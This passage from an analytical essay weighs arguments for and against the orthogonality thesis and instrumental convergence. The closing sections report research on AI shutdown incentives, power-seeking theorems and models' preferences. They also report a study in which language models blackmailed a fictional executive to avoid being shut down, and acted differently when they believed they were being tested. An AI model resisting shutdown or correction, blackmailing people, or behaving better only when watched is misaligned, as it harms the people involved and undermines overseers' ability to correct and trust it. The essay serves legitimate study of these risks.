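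She rightly considers this weaker than her argument from the limits of real minds. The farmers' choices don't distinguish them, but an engineer who had written a farmer as a computer program could look up the number it uses as the probability of rain. Also, if any change in values can be redescribed as a change in beliefs, a defender of orthogonality can redescribe all of Taylor's changes that way and insist that the final goal stayed the same. The example is more useful as a warning to safety researchers. What a machine does depends on both its beliefs and its values, so a machine with impeccable values could still do terrible things if it had odd beliefs about questions that no evidence can settle.

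### Goals in a changing picture of the world

Taylor also appeals to ontology shifts, the changes in a mind's picture of the world that lumpenspace considers a disadvantage for a paperclip maximiser. Some of these shifts are harmless. When people learned that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, thirsty people still wanted the same thing, because the new description only added detail to the old one.

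Other shifts leave no exact translation of the old goal. Isaac Newton might have built a machine whose only goal was to make all the clocks in the galaxy strike noon at the same moment. If the machine then discovered relativity, it would learn that two distant events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. It could choose one observer's point of view, count a near miss as good enough, or give up on distant clocks, but its old goal doesn't determine which. Taylor compares such cases to a person whose mental plan of a house leaves out some rooms and connects others wrongly. The person can fit the plan to the real house only by warping the plan.

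Human values may face the same difficulty, since they evolved before anyone knew any physics. For example, someone may believe that she remains the same person because she keeps the same atoms, and then learn that swapping one atom for an identical one has no meaning in physics. MIRI researchers have tried to find a general method of translating goals, but Taylor finds their attempts unsatisfying. She concludes that some goals suit some levels of intelligence better than others, and that a paperclip goal suits roughly the human level.

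The obvious reply is that the machine keeps its goal and reinterprets it as faithfully as it can. This is doubtful for clocks, because several interpretations are equally faithful. It is more plausible for paperclips, and the choice of interpretation would hardly matter to anyone the machine endangered, since it would probably use the same iron in any case.

### What obliqueness would mean for safety

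Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from the diagonal, which would put her much closer to Land than to Bostrom. She admits it is unclear what this number measures. She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a strong current, where the pilot must mostly go with the current and choose a course that allows for it.

Wei Dai commented that alignment seemed as important as ever, as long as mature superintelligences could end up with different values and only some of those values matched what people value or ought to value. Taylor replied that people would have less influence than Yudkowsky assumes, and that whatever they did influence would be only a translation of their values. She thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have, and would rather think about modest increases in intelligence. Wei Dai answered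 that nobody could yet rule out a general solution to the translation problem, and he wanted to keep humanity's options open, for instance by pausing AI development. Taylor thought it dangerous to let a small chance of enormous influence dictate what people do now, and said that past attempts to seize control of the whole future have mostly gone badly.

Häggström describes a way to picture this disagreement, suggested to him by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goal is a point that moves as the machine reflects, and the disagreement is about where that point can come to rest. If Bostrom is right, it can rest almost anywhere. If every intelligent mind ends up with the same goal, there is only one resting place. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, and designers would then have to make sure that the machine started in a region that led to a good one.

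On this picture, Wei Dai is right about the stakes. If there were only two resting places, and people survived at one and died at the other, it would matter enormously which one the machine reached. Taylor may still be right that people cannot do much to affect which one it reaches, or that no resting place would look like current human values. But those are reasons for pessimism about alignment, and neither is a reason to expect a superintelligence to be safe.

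### The moral realist's claim

It is easy to confuse these objections with an older and more hopeful one, which is that intelligent minds discover what is good and then pursue it. Taylor says explicitly that her thesis doesn't imply this. Müller and Cannon tried to avoid assuming that there are moral facts, although Häggström thinks the assumption is implicit throughout their paper. By contrast, Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, relies on it openly. The pseudonymous blogger's argument runs:

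1. There are objective moral facts, such as that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, just as it would discover mathematical facts.
3. A fully rational mind would pursue what it knew to be worth pursuing.
4. So a fully rational superintelligence would not spend its time making paperclips.

Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, about an 85% chance of being true. Allowing for doubts about the other steps in his argument, he gives the orthogonality thesis roughly a 50% chance, and he still thinks there is about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity. Bostrom declined to say whether the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the man plainly is, and that a mind far cleverer than von Neumann's would likewise recognize that pursuing paperclips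 is irrational.

One commenter replied that this treats two kinds of rationality as one. Procedural rationality means weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, and is close to what people mean by intelligence. Substantive rationality means caring about the right things, and is closer to wisdom. The commenter pictured beliefs as a spider's web with many centres, each a perfectly coherent set of views. In this picture, reasoning moves a mind from its starting point towards a nearby centre, but nothing distinguishes the centre where the views are true from the others. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets people grasp truths that are new to them, as well as making their existing beliefs more coherent.

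Even if he is right about people, his comparison with mathematics has a weakness. A paperclip maximiser with false beliefs about arithmetic will build factories that don't work, so it has a strong reason to correct them. False beliefs about morality needn't reduce its output. It would probably still learn a lot about ethics to predict and persuade people, but it could do that by learning what they believe, without asking whether they are right.

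The third step is about motivation. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% did the same for moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive or reason to do it. Dung argues that even if internalism is correct, a superintelligence could still kill everyone. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics may lecture brilliantly about duty and feel no pull towards doing it, but they say that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, they would say that a superintelligence that announces "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone never sincerely judged that killing was wrong.

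People also cite recent language models to support the idea that intelligence brings goodness. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural category, one participant claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and came to understand what it means to be good. Their behaviour is some evidence that ability and moral understanding can grow together. But these models learned from an immense amount of human writing, and their makers also trained them to behave well, so nobody can tell from them what greater intelligence would have done to their goals without either influence.

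The hopeful view needs three claims, which Häggström together calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn it, and any such mind that learns it must act on it. He is sceptical, but concedes that if all three were true, his defence of the paperclip maximiser would fail, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable goal of that kind. Even then, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it might turn human beings into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing people were objectively good, the machine ought to do it.

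## The attempt to derive purpose from thermodynamics

Moral realists hope that any intelligent mind would recognise what is good. The founders of e/acc looked for a purpose in physics instead. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along. (Beff Jezos is Verdon's pseudonym.) They wrote the document quickly, as a list of short points. In plain words, the argument runs:

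1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy.
2. Life began in this way, and living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence continues the process more quickly, by finding patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds. Markets send resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.
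5. The universe therefore favours bigger and smarter civilisations.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and accelerate it.

Entropy is roughly a measure of how spread out energy and matter are. When petrol burns, most of its energy ends up as heat in the surrounding air, where it is no longer much use, and the total entropy goes up.

Verdon's later statements still draw on physics. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." A later interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, includes more than twenty minutes on e/acc's physics.

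### The cost of making a copy

The physics comes from Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he worked out how much heat a living thing must give off when it copies itself. He started from the principle that almost any process could in principle run backwards. A broken egg could reassemble itself if all its atoms happened to move the right way, but this is extremely unlikely. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely its reverse can be. A process that produces *s* units of entropy, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, can be at most e<sup>*s*</sup> times as likely as its reverse.

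Suppose something copies itself at a rate *g*, and each copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate *d*. Copying is then *g*/*d* times as likely as its reverse, so the total entropy produced per copy must satisfy:

*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*d*)

If *g*/*d* is one million, as it would be for a molecule that copied itself about once an hour and lasted about 114 years, the minimum is about 13.8 units. A living cell dissipates more than that, about 20 units, when it breaks down a single molecule of its fuel, ATP.

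England used this reasoning to compare RNA with DNA. One RNA molecule doubled every hour in the laboratory, and RNA takes about four years to break down. He calculated that the copying reaction had to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts for roughly 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16, so DNA could not copy itself that fast using the same reaction.

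England's result sets a minimum for entropy production, but it does not imply that matter tends to produce as much entropy as possible. England was impressed that the bacterium *E. coli* produces so little heat, less than three times the minimum he had calculated for it. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the physics of cells, interprets his result as a limit on growth, with more dissipation allowing faster growth. This gives Verdon and bayeslord some support, though a cell can also dissipate more without growing faster. Most of the review is about how molecular machines use dissipation well or avoid it, because natural selection should favour the ones that perform best.

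Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, doubts that the formula limits living things. In the formula, *d* is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly what it was made from. But bacteria die through chemical processes other than turning back into sugar and oxygen, and no general law connects the speed of those processes with the entropy produced in copying. About one *E. coli* in 2,000 dies per generation. If *d* is that death rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, but the bacterium produces about 330 billion, so the minimum is too low to be useful to a biologist.

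Kolchinsky also argues that nothing could both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at a steady rate per individual, as the formula assumes. If something did, the minimum entropy per copy would rise with the logarithm of the population, so no finite amount would be enough for every population size.

### Dissipative adaptation

The first step of the e/acc argument also relies on the idea of dissipative adaptation. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and his colleagues, proposes that organised structures emerge and last because forming them reliably involves absorbing extra work and giving it off as heat.

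When someone keeps shaking a ridged tray of beads, a shake occasionally hits a bead at the right moment and sends it over a ridge. The bead loses its energy as heat when it lands, and a weaker shake will not send it back. Over time, the beads collect in places that a strong push can get them into and that are hard to leave. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes a general tendency for the most likely and lasting arrangements to be those that have absorbed a lot of work and then released heat.

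That claim is about how matter reached its present arrangement, not what it will do next. A bead that has settled behind a high ridge may barely respond to further shaking. Verdon and bayeslord's argument requires matter to become steadily better at capturing energy. England and his colleagues did suggest why living things might do this. A structure that uses energy to change its shape usually loses whatever made it good at absorbing energy, but one that copies itself can change its surroundings while keeping its own pattern.

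The LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but not the conclusions e/acc draws from it. Dissipation is only one of four terms in the equation England uses to compare the likelihood of two outcomes. The others concern how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much the dissipation varies between the routes to each outcome. More dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if the other terms don't outweigh it.

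The essay's test case for the theory is a tree in a sealed patch of soil. The tree captures sunlight, uses some of it to make sugar and eventually releases all the energy as heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would heat the soil directly. A leafy patch may absorb a little more light than bare soil, but the difference is too small to explain why there are trees. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total, yet as far as anyone knows it is lifeless. Predicting which planets will have life still requires studying their chemistry.

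Extending the theory to the whole universe is even harder. England's equation describes matter that continually receives usable energy from an outside source, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe has no such source, so the equation does not apply to it.

Even where the theory applies, minds have no special place in it. A campfire that burns a kilogram of wood an hour gives off more than forty times as much heat as a person at rest. A civilisation can use far more energy than a campfire, but so could a paperclip maximiser that turned whole planets into factories. If physics did favour whatever captures the most energy, it might favour such a machine, and Bostrom's claim that intelligence can serve a pointless goal would be unaffected.

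### From evolution to regulation

Verdon and bayeslord also argue that governments should leave AI alone. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Suppose half of a population of bacteria leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, for an average of two. Three quarters of the next generation then belong to the more fertile kind, and if each kind keeps reproducing at the same rate, the average rises to 2.5. If every bacterium had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety, and that officials cannot understand an economy well enough to steer it.

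Experimenting in this way works only if the failures leave the rest of the population alive. It is a reasonable argument for leaving restaurants alone, because bad restaurants close and good ones remain without anyone having to know in advance which was which. But if one company's AI could kill everyone, encouraging more companies to try different designs would also increase the chance that one of them does. Another problem is that fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in leaving descendants, and what spreads fastest need not be good for anyone.

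### Whether people should help

Even if the universe did favour larger and more intelligent civilisations, people would still need a reason to want what it favours. For most of history a large share of children died young, and nobody thinks doctors were wrong to interfere. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that a tendency people can choose to resist can't be very strong, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can stop civilisation from growing, they have to ask whether they should, and they can't settle that using England's equations.

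Maximising entropy would in any case be a strange aim. The essay compares feeding a colony of *E. coli* with throwing the same food into a black hole with the mass of a star. The black hole produces vastly more entropy, no matter how long the bacteria multiply. Anyone who took the aim literally would have to prefer the black hole to any civilisation that used the same matter.

England himself did not find purpose in the physics. In his 2012 paper, he writes that physicists cannot attribute any more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to the atoms of the sugar it eats. In a 2020 podcast, Mindscape's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, he said that there is no sharp distinction in physics between a table and a frog, and that people who call something alive are using a category from biology. He was also wary of others using his work to push in directions that did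 not interest him, though he was talking about religion, as e/acc did not exist yet.

The argument is more defensible without the will of the universe. Verdon and bayeslord warn that trying to keep civilisation as it is would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure", and note that most free energy lies beyond the Earth. If they are right, someone who already wants civilisation to last has a practical reason to let it grow. Verdon seems to allow for such revisions, since Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that he calls e/acc a framework other people can adapt. But most AI safety researchers also want civilisation to last. They disagree with Verdon about whether building superintelligence quickly makes that more likely, and thermodynamics has no bearing on that question.

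### Order and waste heat

Verdon and bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but Land's view of entropy is nearly the opposite of theirs. He holds that things work by *reducing* entropy locally, which means making some part of the world more ordered. A refrigerator, for example, works by keeping its inside cold.

The two views describe the same physics but differ about what counts as the achievement. A refrigerator can cool its inside only by warming the kitchen, and total entropy rises. One view values the cold interior, and the other values the rise in entropy. Suppose two refrigerators keep food equally cold, but the second uses twice as much electricity. By Land's standard, they do the same job and the second wastes energy. If the goal were to turn free energy into entropy, the second would be better.

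Verdon and bayeslord don't hold either view consistently. Early in their list, they write that the universe favours matter that converts more free energy to entropy. Later they describe the aim as converting free energy to "utility", which makes waste heat a loss. The later view is more sensible, and it fits the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, since extropy is a word for the opposite of entropy. But the goal then no longer comes from physics, because thermodynamics doesn't determine what counts as useful.

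### Zombie intelligences

Verdon and bayeslord do not object to non-biological minds eventually carrying intelligence to the stars. One worry is that these successors might be "zombies", which would think and act without experiencing anything. A galaxy full of them could be busy and inventive with no one there to enjoy it. Verdon and bayeslord answer that the worry is unnecessary because zombies would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds.

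They base this on the idea that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, as water freezes at a certain temperature. They give no evidence for it, and England's work provides none. His equations deal with heat, work and probability. If two machines moved the same atoms in the same way, the equations would treat them alike even if only one felt anything. Natural selection could favour the conscious machine only if consciousness changed what it did. Verdon and bayeslord would have to identify that change and explain why an unconscious machine couldn't do the same thing another way. If feeling used extra energy and brought no benefit, the unconscious machine would have the advantage. Even Turing Church, which sympathises with e/acc and accepts the will of the universe, suspects that explaining consciousness will take new physics.

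A conscious machine could also be dangerous, just as Genghis Khan was conscious and dangerous. According to a defender of Verdon in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. But an outcome can happen even if it makes the world worse. Killing everyone might not reduce the amount of consciousness either, if the machines that replaced people were conscious and far more numerous. If the defender's account is accurate, Verdon judges futures by how much consciousness they contain, and he did not get that value from thermodynamics.

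## The claim that machines want nothing

Verdon expects the machines of the future to be conscious, and Land expects them to value nothing above thought. Andreessen denies that they could value anything. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error gives something a property that nothing of its kind could have, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. His argument runs roughly:

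1. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of natural selection shaped them to do so.
2. AI has no such history. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. AI is not alive, and only living things want anything.
4. So AI has no goals and cannot decide to kill anyone.

AI will not come alive, he adds, "any more than your toaster will".

The argument is right about animals, but the safety argument doesn't depend on AI being alive. A chess program isn't alive, yet it moves its queen out of danger because losing the queen would make it less likely to win. Someone who thinks that only living things have wants can say that the program doesn't want to keep its queen, but the queen is just as hard for a human opponent to capture. Bostrom's argument requires goals only in the sense that a system picks actions according to their likely effects.

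Describing AI as code that people build is also a little misleading. Engineers write the program that trains a language model, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. People may still control the result, but Andreessen can't use that as a premise, because the dispute is about whether people can control a very capable system.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, pointed out another difficulty in his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay. Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, but later describes AI as a machine with no more wants than a toaster. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could answer that he only meant the tutor will behave like a compassionate person. But if a machine doesn't need feelings to behave compassionately, it doesn't need them to behave ruthlessly either.

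Andreessen also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. He has a point, since nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one. But predictions about weaker systems can be tested, and his own category-error argument is less testable than the view he attacks. If AI cannot have goals because of the kind of thing it is, no experiment could show that it has them.

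His more recent remarks rely less on claims about what kind of thing AI is. In a podcast that his firm, a16z, reposted as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he discusses coding agents and self-improving AI and argues that a messy world of eight billion people will change more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect. This prediction could be true whether or not machines have goals.

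### Intelligence without ambition

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he wrote on the subject, are not accelerationists, and their claim is more careful than Andreessen's. Both accept that a machine can have goals, but deny that being intelligent gives it any, least of all a desire to dominate.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks that people who imagine robots overthrowing their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Despots exist, he argues, because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and an engineer has no reason to copy the part of the brain that produces them. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he notes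 that jet planes fly better than eagles but don't carry off cattle.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination, any more than horns do. They compare the sexes in other intelligent species. Male elephants often fight for dominance and male orangutans sometimes do, because they compete for mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

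These arguments are compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and LeCun and Zador write that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Bostrom would agree with both statements. Of the writers in this dispute, Land comes closest to believing that intelligence brings its own ambitions. Pinker and LeCun disagree with Bostrom about instrumental convergence, because they doubt that a machine with a harmless goal would come to seek survival or power as a means to that goal.

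The safety argument predicts a kind of harm that requires no interest in rank and no testosterone. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat harms the frogs living there without any wish to dominate them. The comparison with elephants therefore doesn't help much with the question of whether machines could cause this kind of harm.

Pinker has a separate argument against stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, such as an AI that floods a town because people asked it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He considers these stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI that can rearrange matter but cannot understand a request. Working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, he says, so an intelligent robot told to "kill the light" would not shoot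 the lamp.

Pinker is probably right that a very intelligent machine would know what people meant. But a tax lawyer can know exactly what the legislature meant and still look for the loophole. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, then a machine could understand a request without wanting to carry it out as intended. Pinker's own principle therefore undermines his reassurance about literal-minded machines. His remaining point, that engineers test their products and improve them gradually, depends on how careful people are and on what their tests can detect.

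### Andreessen against Land

Andreessen holds that machines have no drives, while Land holds that intelligence cannot exist without them. Both start from the observation that machines did not evolve as animals did. Andreessen infers that machines lack animals' evolved will to survive, and Land infers that machine intelligence is free to pursue its own growth because it isn't tied to reproduction.

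Suppose a company asks a very capable AI to design its own replacement. On Andreessen's view, the AI will produce a design as a calculator produces a sum, with no stake in the outcome. On Land's view, such an AI is already working to increase its own intelligence, whatever the company asked for. Someone reassured by Andreessen's view cannot also accept Land's, even though Andreessen names Land among his patron saints.

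Andreessen and Land could both be wrong. An AI might pursue a goal that its training gave it and protect itself only when doing so helps achieve that goal. It would then have drives, which Andreessen denies, but those drives would not be purposes in their own right, as Land claims they are. Evidence that machines protect themselves would therefore count against Andreessen without necessarily supporting Land.

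### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues that a machine can have a reason to survive without an instinct to do so. A robot told to fetch coffee, he says, "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He and LeCun argued about this in 2019 in public comments on LeCun and Zador's article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

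Russell describes a tiny imaginary world in which the robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off before it delivers the coffee. If a delivered coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect:

- 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button

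Pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a fear of death.

LeCun replied, without disputing the arithmetic, that nobody would build such a robot, any more than a car company would leave out the brakes. If engineers add a penalty *c* for disabling a person, the robot will press the button only when *p* is greater than *c*. With a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty worth a tenth of a coffee is enough to protect the person. Russell's example shows what happens when the goal leaves something out, but LeCun is right that engineers can include the most obvious things.

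The penalty covers only what its designers thought of. A robot with a penalty for disabling people could still lock the kitchen door. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many such conditions to list, and that companies are under pressure to sell a product before listing enough of them.

LeCun also said that the robot's interest in survival would vanish once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of a robot that makes one delivery but less true of one that must supply an office every morning for ten years, which gives engineers a good reason to prefer short, limited tasks. He added that people could correct a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved, which is easier than correcting a person because engineers can change the machine directly. But a machine that foresaw the change would have a reason to prevent it, as Bostrom's pi machine does.

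Zador objected that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because they may fight back, and that an omnipotent one could put a force field around its off switch instead. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not what anyone would normally choose. Russell found the force field alarming too, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

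Their most concrete disagreement was about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, which he took as proof that people can fix a bad objective. Russell answered that the example supported his own argument. LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful machine, yet Facebook had done so with a system that reached billions of people. Facebook could correct the mistake because the system did not resist. The example therefore shows that capable engineers do choose bad objectives, but not that a machine would resist having one corrected.

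Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to sum up the debate by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. On that reading, the two sides disagree less about whether machines want anything than about how much certainty people should demand.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan pleasing its owner, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance to its upsetting her, which would be worth −10. Carrying out the plan without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves its off switch with its owner, who knows what she wants, she will let a good plan proceed and stop a bad one, which raises the expected value to 6.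 The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. This reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about what she wants, and weakens if she makes mistakes. The example supports part of what LeCun says, because a machine with a goal need not resist shutdown, but it works only because the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants.

### Counting the goals that make power useful

Russell's example is one robot with one goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show something more general in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by asking what an agent that always acts optimally would do under most possible reward functions. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

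They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent in it could expect to do, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward that the best course of action would bring, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent gets that reward no matter what it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

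Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or keep running and then choose one of three places to stay forever. The reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot is switched off, it has no choices left, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If it keeps running, it can choose the best of three rewards, so its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

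The same example shows what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 6 of them being off gets the highest reward. In the other 18, a robot patient enough to care only about where it ends up should avoid being switched off. With *n* final states besides off, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 100% as *n* grows. The general theorem applies to environments with certain symmetries, where at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards favour the action that keeps more options open.

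The theorem answers the claim that an agent can't have a reason to avoid shutdown unless somebody gives it a survival instinct. It does not show how often real systems will resist. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, so what is true of most possible rewards may not be true of the ones they choose. The theorem also concerns agents that act optimally, which trained systems don't do.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine a similar question in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asked which kinds of choice agents would tend to make if their desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which agrees with Turner. He also found biases towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards leaving less to chance. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

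A simple example reproduces the preference for leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. The toss is best less often because an average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single random number. This bias is small, and when there are many options, any particular one can still be very unlikely. Gallow concludes that such biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

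Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains what is missing. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often treat as one:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

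Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that Turner's theorem doesn't show that machines would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways. He knows money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, power might be useful to a machine that still wouldn't ruin humanity to get it. The robot in the example with four final states supports his argument, since it has a reason to stay on but needs only three places to go, not control of the world.

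His distinction is good, and it shows how far the safety argument must go beyond Russell's coffee robot. But he may be asking for more than the argument requires. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, but a single sufficiently powerful agent could cause a catastrophe. Thorstad also leaves banks alone because of his other values, and whether a machine will have similar values is part of the dispute.

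### Whether language models have preferences

Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals can partly be tested by experiment. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers used 500 descriptions and repeated the questions with the options swapped, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

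They then looked for a set of utilities that would fit the answers. Because answers vary, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance σ<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup>. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

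The fit improved as models grew larger. Muddled preferences can form cycles, as with the man who kept paying to swap his drinks. An agent that answered by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because 2 of the 8 possible answer patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

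The results fit Taylor's expectation that preferences become more consistent as intelligence increases. They also make it hard to claim that nothing in a language model resembles a preference. But the experiment measured what models answer, not what they do when given the chance. The format also forced them to choose where they might otherwise have said they had no view. A model might answer consistently because it has learned to imitate people who do.

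Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, including models from different families. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. Land's admirers might instead see it as a sign that intelligence leads every mind to the same values. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different material and see whether they still agreed. The shared values included political leanings and unequal valuations of human lives, rather than a single-minded devotion to intelligence. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

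Larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power by force, which fits the view of Pinker and LeCun. Their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with size. But larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Bostrom would predict this of an agent with goals to protect, though the researchers say it doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

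### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested behaviour more directly. It gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model was assigned a goal, then read emails revealing that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

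The researchers also varied the circumstances. Some models resorted to blackmail when faced with either the threat of replacement or the conflict with the firm's new direction alone, but no model did so when faced with neither. This is roughly the pattern Russell would expect, since the models misbehaved when something stood in the way of their goal or their continued operation. His explanation fits less well for the runs with a threat but no conflict, because a replacement doing the same job would serve the goal about as well. Imitation may explain those runs better, since the models were trained on many stories about people and computers who would do anything to stay alive.

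Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. That might mean it behaved better when it expected someone to be watching. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways, because they were defined by what the model said rather than assigned at random. Anthropic said it knew of no case of this behaviour in actual use.

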